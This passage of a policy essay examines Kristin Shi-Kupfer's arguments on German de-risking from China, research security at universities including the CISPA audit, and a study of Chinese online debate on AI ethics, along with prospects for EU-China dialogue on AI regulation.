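Shi-Kupfer appears to have published no recommendation on de-risking since the EU and Germany adopted the policy in 2023. A MERICS podcast with her in March 2025 was about how the German election looked from China. Her view of current policy is therefore unknown, but some of her older claims can be checked against later events.

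The claim that Germany could be firm with China without serious harm to itself has held up only in part. In 2021 the discussion was mostly about sales and profits in China. By 2026 supplies were the more serious problem, because a carmaker can get through a bad year of sales in China but has to stop production if it can't get magnets or batteries. According to the Bundesregierung's *Stand des De-Riskings von China* (2026), the German government's answer to questions from the Left party, China accounted for 86.5 per cent of Germany's imports of high-purity magnesium in 2025 and 91.8 per cent of its imports of boron carbide, a very hard material. Chinese lithium-ion batteries made up half the value of all German battery imports.

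Europe's bargaining power has also shrunk. In 2021 Shi-Kupfer pointed out that China needed specialised European machines and would find it hard to end that dependence. Wessling and Bartsch (2026) write in *Germany*, a chapter in a report by European China researchers, that China now depends less on Germany for high-tech products and specialised knowledge. According to German engineering association figures they cite, Chinese machinery deliveries to the EU rose from 20 billion euros in 2018 to 48.7 billion in 2025.

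The government says that it is continuing the 2023 China strategy and that rivalry is becoming more prominent because of China's conduct. It supports an expert commission to review economic relations with China that affect security. When the Left Party asked which indicators the government uses to measure de-risking, the government referred to its introductory remarks, which contain none. Without a public measure, nobody outside the government can tell whether the policy is working. The government also keeps its internal analyses of possible supply stoppages secret.

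Shi-Kupfer named China and its legal system as the problem, whereas the government describes the EU's measures as neutral between countries. Neutral rules are easier to defend under trade law, but they make it harder to say openly why a supplier is a risk. Procurement rules also differ from her proposals. EU law now requires public buyers of wind turbines and some other clean technologies to consider resilience when a substantial share of the technology or its parts comes from a non-EU country. This uses public purchasing for a political purpose, as she had suggested, but the criterion is dependence, so a supplier with an appalling human rights record could still meet it. In its answer, the government mentions raising concerns about human rights in China in its various dialogues.

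German business has never fully accepted de-risking. Schüller (2025) found open disagreement between companies and the government, and within the coalition that wrote the 2023 strategy. In *How the Tables Are Turning Between Germany and China* (2026), Deutsche Welle asked how committed Chancellor Friedrich Merz was to a policy that many businesses seem to oppose. About 30 companies and associations, including Volkswagen, went with Merz to China in February 2026, and during the visit he called for more Chinese investment in Germany. Such investment need not contradict de-risking, since a Chinese battery factory in Thuringia is easier to supervise than a German laboratory in Shanghai. But it creates new ties that a later government may find hard to cut.

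### Conditions for joint research

In her 2020 statement, Shi-Kupfer asked public institutions to commit voluntarily to protecting human rights, for example in digital research projects with China. She also asked them to reject any censorship of events and publications about China. She meant these commitments to supplement legal rules, so their being non-binding matters only where no legal rule applies. This is often the case in research, because the German constitution protects academic freedom and universities choose their own partners.

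She made the point more sharply in *Soft Power und harte Fakten*, a magazine essay written with Christian Soffel, her fellow Sinologist in Trier (Shi-Kupfer and Soffel, 2021). Soffel's *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2021) lists the essay as *Das Ende der Naivität* (The End of Naivety). The essay begins with a children's book about the coronavirus in which a schoolboy says that the virus comes from China. After protests, including a complaint from a Chinese consulate, the publisher apologised and destroyed all copies. Shi-Kupfer and Soffel blame a lack of backbone in Germany as much as pressure from Beijing. They argue that avoiding tension with China can't be the highest priority of a liberal democracy.

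The essay argues that Germans should stop repeating that they have to cooperate with China. They should rigorously check each research or other joint project with Chinese institutions against their own interests and values, and tell the Chinese side that they are doing so. They must also be ready to break with official China at times, because only then can they support the Chinese who want open cooperation. The essay mentions Jia Qingguo, a political scientist who had publicly criticised Beijing's tightening control over academics' foreign contacts. It doesn't discuss the risk that when a German university ends a partnership, it may lose touch with such critical colleagues, who usually work at official institutions.

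The test remains vague. A joint battery project might serve Germany's interests but conflict with its values if the partner university also works for the Chinese army, and the essay doesn't specify which should prevail. Shi-Kupfer and Soffel are much more precise about Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language and culture centres at many universities. Their *Hintergrundinformationen zu Status und Zukunft der Konfuzius-Institute* (2020, last updated July 2023) calls it very problematic for German universities to remain part of such an institute's structure. Chinese staff must report to the embassy, so information about researchers and their projects can leak, which puts pressure on critical scholars and on students from Hong Kong and Taiwan. Funding can also influence what a university teaches. They don't object to an institute that operates as an independent association outside the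 university. This is the closest Shi-Kupfer has come to a statement on research security since 2023, and it concerns language courses and lectures rather than laboratories.

### Self-regulation and the CISPA case

Germany has relied on voluntary checks for years, and Laha describes the result as a patchwork. One example is how universities responded to the China Scholarship Council, which pays for Chinese researchers to work abroad. In 2023 reporters revealed that some of its contracts required scholars to pay fines if they acted against the interests of the party-state. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg suspended its programme, while the Free University of Berlin, which had 480 of these scholars, chose to rewrite the contracts. Both decisions are defensible, but a scholar whom one university turns away can apply to another. Transparency has also been poor. Journalists often had to file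 freedom of information requests to learn how much money universities took from Huawei, and even then the information they got was incomplete.

Voluntary checks have some effect. By 2024, German universities were examining Chinese requests much more closely and rejecting some of them, according to Table.Media's *How German academia becomes more aware of risks* (2024). TU Chemnitz tells its researchers that cooperation with Chinese partners needs a fundamentally different approach, particularly in key technologies such as artificial intelligence. However, a single university rarely knows enough about a Chinese laboratory to judge it.

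The Netherlands supplies that knowledge through a national contact point, which researchers can ask about a specific case. It consults the relevant ministries and the intelligence service, and aims to give non-binding advice within days or weeks. Laha recommends a similar office for Germany. It would suit Shi-Kupfer's approach, since universities would still make the decision but could no longer use ignorance as an excuse. The Dutch government has since considered going further with a law to screen individual students, which the country's academy of sciences opposes.

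Many scientists and companies think the greater danger is losing their Chinese partners. Wessling and Bartsch cite a survey by the Max Planck Society, a leading German research organisation, in which 55 per cent of respondents called collaboration with China important or essential for their work. In a survey by the German Chamber of Commerce in China, 68 per cent of German firms favoured joint research and development. The chamber surveyed companies that already do business in China, so its figure probably overstates support among all German firms. In *Regionally anchored, nationally networked* (Table.Media, 2025), five German academics call international cooperation a precondition for scientific progress and want permanent funding for regional centres of expertise on China. The DAAD, Germany's academic exchange service, wants universities to secure access to leading Chinese research while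 protecting national security.

These are good arguments against ending cooperation, which Shi-Kupfer never proposed, but weaker ones against checking projects case by case. The main difficulty is that the most valuable projects are often the most sensitive, because joint research concentrates on the sciences and engineering fields central to Beijing's innovation plans.

In 2026 a dispute over CISPA, a publicly funded cybersecurity research centre in Saarbrücken, showed how far voluntary checks can fall short. *Forschungsministerium verlangt Aufklärung von Cispa* (2026) reports that in June the federal research ministry promised a quick clarification after a press report on the centre's suspected contacts with China. According to osna.fm's *Security Scrutiny* (2026), Johannes Schätzl, the Social Democrats' digital policy spokesperson, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that cybersecurity research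 could matter for defence and demanded a comprehensive review of work with institutions close to China's security agencies. In Saarland, the Christian Democrats wanted to know how the state government had supervised the centre.

According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026), auditors had concluded by September that CISPA had not protected its data sufficiently, but their report remained confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the failings were, and the auditors' conclusion doesn't prove that anything reached China. Laha lists the Helmholtz Association, to which CISPA belongs, among the organisations that had voluntarily expanded their internal checks, but those checks did not prevent the failings.

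The government had agreed on a national framework for research security at the end of 2025, with plans for a central platform. After the audit, politicians from the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats and the Greens called for a nationwide review of research security, as *Politiker fordern Sicherheitscheks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026) reported. They were worried about losing sensitive knowledge, whereas Shi-Kupfer's 2020 proposal was about complicity in human rights abuses. A German laboratory could satisfy the first concern by guarding its data perfectly and still raise the second by helping a Chinese partner improve software that recognises faces in a crowd.

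## AI ethics and dialogue with Chinese scholars

Shi-Kupfer's argument for breaking with official China when necessary assumes that other Chinese people want open cooperation. Her research on artificial intelligence suggests who they might be. In 2021 she and Yishu Mao, of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, published *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, a study of how Chinese internet users discussed the subject. They had already written about it in *What's hyped and what's real* (2020), a policy brief in a collection by a German expert group on innovation partnership with China. Shi-Kupfer returned to the subject in *Dystopian Concerns and Engineered Excitement*, a guest lecture she gave to the Trier philosophers in January 2024.

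### What Chinese users wrote

The 2021 article compares WeChat and Zhihu. WeChat is China's most popular app, and its public accounts let people and organisations publish articles to subscribers. Zhihu is a question-and-answer forum with many users who work in technology or study computer science. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched both for the Chinese terms for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", up to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates, advertisements and plain news reports, they kept 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts (three answers to each of 124 questions). For each text they recorded who wrote it, whether the author saw risks or opportunities, and the author's concerns and recommendations.

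| | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of authors | Researchers, 47.1% | General public, 65.3% |
| Texts that saw mainly risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Texts that saw mainly benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Concern: who is responsible when AI fails | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Concern: privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Concern: bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Concern: inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Concern: jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% |
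| Texts with recommendations | 63.5% | 14.2% |

The debate on WeChat was mainly among professionals. Media outlets and the technology industry each wrote about 18 per cent of the articles, and the most prolific account belonged to the research institute of Tencent, the company that owns WeChat. Since 2017 the institute had been introducing foreign, especially European, AI principles to Chinese readers. Civil society was almost absent, with one environmental organisation and no group devoted to AI.

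The WeChat authors knew the Western debate well. About 30 per cent cited American sources, 8 per cent European ones and 29 per cent both. The principles they cited most often were the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional "Three Laws of Robotics", but they also frequently cited the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Several academic papers discussed applying the Commission's guidelines to Chinese schools and hospitals. Zhihu users seldom cited anything except science fiction such as *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*.

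Nearly a third of the recommendations on WeChat were for laws and standards, while the most common advice on Zhihu was that people should adapt, for example by learning to program. One of the more concrete worries came from Du Junfei, a sociology professor, who described a family that had to carry a 94-year-old woman to a bank and hold her up so that a camera could recognise her face.

These figures do not come from a representative sample, because the search engines determined which texts Mao and Shi-Kupfer could find. The two compared their judgements on 20 texts from each platform, and then each seems to have classified the texts from only one. Some of the difference between WeChat and Zhihu may therefore come from differences in how they judged the texts.

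The sample also contains very little about the state. When WeChat authors wrote about biased AI, most of their examples were foreign, such as an Amazon recruiting program that favoured men. The Chinese examples concerned online shops that charge some customers more than others. The article gives figures for healthcare, self-driving cars, courts, weapons and several other fields, but none for police surveillance. This is partly because the search terms missed texts about facial recognition that never mention AI, as Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge. Beyond that, it is impossible to tell whether people weren't interested, avoided the subject or had their posts deleted.

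Foreign observers had expected Chinese AI principles to put social responsibility above individual rights, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that privacy and bias, which affect individuals, were among the main concerns on WeChat. They are cautiously hopeful that the two sides might agree on what values such as privacy and security require in practice, and want researchers to test this. They see their results as "impetus for ongoing societal engagement" even when governments disagree. But they also report that international cooperation was not a leading recommendation on WeChat and mattered even less on Zhihu, so Europeans who want a dialogue can't assume that many Chinese are asking for one.

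### The 2023 report on strategic autonomy

Shi-Kupfer compared Europe and China in *Value differences in Europe and China in the field of AI*, a German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) podcast for Digital Power China, a consortium of China experts and engineers from eight European institutions. Tim Rühlig, the consortium's convenor, interviewed her and Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre. The podcast accompanied *Europe's Strategic Technology Autonomy From China* (2023), a report that Rühlig edited and to which both interviewees contributed. The report includes a chapter on the ethics of artificial intelligence in the EU and China.

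The podcast does not show who wrote the ethics chapter. Leiden Asia Centre's *DPC Report* credits van der Lugt with a different chapter, on connected cars. Shi-Kupfer plausibly wrote the ethics chapter, but the report also contains a chapter on AI in urban security and European values, which would also fit the podcast's topic. Her advice to the EU in this project therefore remains unconfirmed. The executive summary cannot be used to infer it, because the consortium holds each author responsible for their own views.

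The summary places ethics within the consortium's concept of open strategic autonomy, which has four goals: resilient supply chains, national security, technological competitiveness, and the defence of values and sustainability. These goals can conflict. In 6G, according to Rühlig, security calls for caution towards Chinese suppliers, but Europe may need to cooperate with China to stay competitive.

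In *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union*, an independent comparison of values, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) find that China's strategy concentrates on innovation and, more recently, on "common prosperity", whereas the EU's aims to protect fundamental rights. The WeChat articles show, however, that Chinese scholars' concerns do not simply follow their government's.

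### China Spektrum and bilingual platforms

Shi-Kupfer currently brings Chinese voices to Germany through China Spektrum, a project of the University of Trier's China Institute and MERICS, funded by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party. The project analyses debates among Chinese experts and internet users and publishes the results in accessible German. According to Trier University's *China Spectrum*, the project is meant to give German actors the knowledge they need to engage with these debates, and digital transformation is one of its three themes.

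Technology has been a side issue in the project's recent work. Its 2025 report, *China's domestic debates under the shadow of geopolitics* (Davey, Sadeler and colleagues 2025), which Shi-Kupfer co-wrote, is mainly about price wars, cultural exports and news headlines. It also describes the pride of Chinese users when DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, released a language model in January 2025 that won admiration abroad. The praise surprised some users. Others doubted that China was winning the technology conflict with Washington. One Zhihu user wrote that although America bans chips and China bans rare earths, the damage "hits us harder".

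The report's section on price wars is more useful to European policymakers. Chinese experts disagreed openly about who was to blame. Some wanted the state to punish companies that sell too cheaply, while others blamed local governments for subsidising too many makers of electric cars and solar panels. A European trade official could learn from this disagreement which reforms have supporters in China. In June 2026 the two newest comments on MERICS's *China Debates* page were about China's internal market and Russian propaganda, so AI ethics was not a priority then either.

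China Spektrum reports what people inside China can still publish. In 2020, Shi-Kupfer proposed to the German parliament that Europe support bilingual platforms run by Chinese journalists and bloggers in Europe. These would add writing that can't be published in China, such as open discussion of police surveillance, and would let Europeans and Chinese read the same text.

Such platforms would be hard to reach from China, where censors block many foreign sites. Writers would also risk retaliation against any relatives in China. Beijing could easily call the writers foreign agents if they took European public money, so an independent foundation would be a better funder than a ministry. The platforms would still serve Chinese people in Europe, who get much of their Chinese-language news through apps that Beijing can censor.

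### The argument for dialogue and its objections

Shi-Kupfer's case for dialogue relies on four claims: opinion in China varies, foreigners can hear some of it, it affects policy, and Europeans gain by engaging with it. She does not appear to have set out this case in one place.

The evidence for plural opinion is good, even though censorship distorts online debate. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite earlier research which found that posts about AI in general largely repeated the official story of economic benefits, and they mention paid commentators who steer discussions. Davey and colleagues report that Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, suspended a user for a week over a joke about make-up in the army. But censorship makes visible opinion narrower than real opinion, so the visible disagreement probably understates the true amount. More recent evidence also suggests that opinion is plural.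 Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed emotions and made particular use of satire, which is harder for censors to catch but easy for foreigners to misread.

Chinese scholars are harder to hear in person than to read. The most prolific academic authors on WeChat included Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Chen Xiaoping of the University of Science and Technology of China. The article counts them as researchers and attributes only 6.1 per cent of the texts to party-state media and government-affiliated organisations. Yet the Academy of Social Sciences is a state body, and the party supervises universities. People in such posts can hold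 independent views but may not be free to express them to a foreign delegation. The state also controls who travels. Pils and Weber note in *Die Debatte über Deutschlands Umgang mit China* that the China Scholarship Council, the state's scholarship body, answers directly to the education ministry.

In March 2021, the Chinese foreign ministry sanctioned ten Europeans and four organisations, including MERICS. It barred the individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and restricted the organisations' dealings with China. Shi-Kupfer was not one of the ten. The greater damage was probably to contacts with Chinese scholars, who now risked trouble at home if they met MERICS researchers. Beijing partially lifted the sanctions in 2025, but that risk remains because it can reimpose them whenever relations worsen.

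This objection is strong against relying on conferences and official exchanges, but much weaker against reading what Chinese people publish, since researchers can do that without a visa. China Spektrum was publishing before Beijing eased the sanctions, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer's article appeared eight months after the sanctions began.

Public opinion in China seems to influence some policy. In 2018 Megvii, a Chinese AI company, showed a system for monitoring pupils' faces and emotions in class. After an outcry on Weibo, the education ministry issued guidelines on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools. The order of events suggests that the criticism mattered, although the ministry may have had its own reasons. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also point to China's 2021 personal data law, which responded to users' concerns about companies. They concede that it did not limit the government's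 use of AI. Online criticism seems to work best when it targets a company and the party has its own reasons to act, so it is unlikely to help people under surveillance in Xinjiang.

Even when a public complaint reaches the party's leaders, its meaning can change. Around 2020, young Chinese used the word "involution" to mock a life of overwork for little reward. In July 2024 the party's Politburo adopted the word to describe ruinous price competition between companies, largely dropping the complaint about working conditions.

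The most serious objection to the claim that Europeans gain from dialogue is that the two sides may seem to agree when they don't. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and the EU, warns against assuming that similar codes of ethics reflect a real consensus. For example, Chinese law, unlike European law, barely restrains the state's own use of data, so two delegations could sign a declaration on privacy and understand it differently.

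The best remedy is to discuss specific cases. Delegates could ask whether a hospital may train a diagnostic program on patients' records without their consent, and then whether the police may search the same records. They might agree about the hospital but not about the police. This would be more useful than a joint statement because each side would know where they disagree. It would also fit Mao and Shi-Kupfer's proposal to examine what values require in practice.

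### Whether to cooperate on regulation

MERICS published *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* in 2021, after Shi-Kupfer had left her post there. The paper struck a similar balance. It called engagement with Chinese actors critical for the EU because China was advancing quickly in AI and gaining influence in standards bodies. But it advised policymakers to treat the Chinese government's talk of AI ethics with great caution and to resist the use and export of AI for surveillance. It found genuine ethical concern in China alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. It also examined public security as a separate field, which the WeChat and Zhihu study had not done.

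Some Europeans wanted to go further by 2026. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview for the Stockholm security institute ISDP, Tom Abram of the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris argued that AI should become a field of cooperation like climate change. He reasoned that misinformation and cyberattacks cross borders, both sides are leading regulators, and China has shown interest in the EU's AI Act. He thinks Europe could learn from China's register of algorithms and its rules on deepfakes. Since 2025 China has required most AI-generated content to carry a visible label and information embedded in the file.

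Abram acknowledges the obstacles. The AI Act targets facial recognition and social scoring, which he describes as common practices in China, and Europeans have preferred to work with Japan and Canada. He contrasts the European "rule of law", which protects society from the state, with a Chinese "rule by law", which empowers the state to protect the social and political order. He also says that Beijing wants global rules that don't expose it to restrictions based on human rights. A European negotiator would therefore have to expect China to use any joint forum to push for such rules.

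Labelling AI-generated videos is a good test of how far cooperation can go. Labelling a video as artificial protects viewers from fraud in both Europe and China. But if the file's metadata also identified the video's creator, the police could use it to find a satirist. European and Chinese engineers could agree on a common label format, provided that Europe kept the creator's identity out of it.

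Abram argues for cooperation between regulators, while Mao and Shi-Kupfer call for contact between societies. The two approaches can support each other, since a negotiator who has read the Chinese public debate knows which official positions are contested in China. That debate offers little guidance on military AI, however. Only 5 per cent of the WeChat articles dealt with autonomous weapons, and Zhihu users hardly mentioned military uses. Abram wants more dialogue on military AI, above all on its links to nuclear weapons. Only governments can conduct these talks, and a common interest in avoiding an accidental war would be reason enough to start, even if the two sides never agreed on what ethics means.
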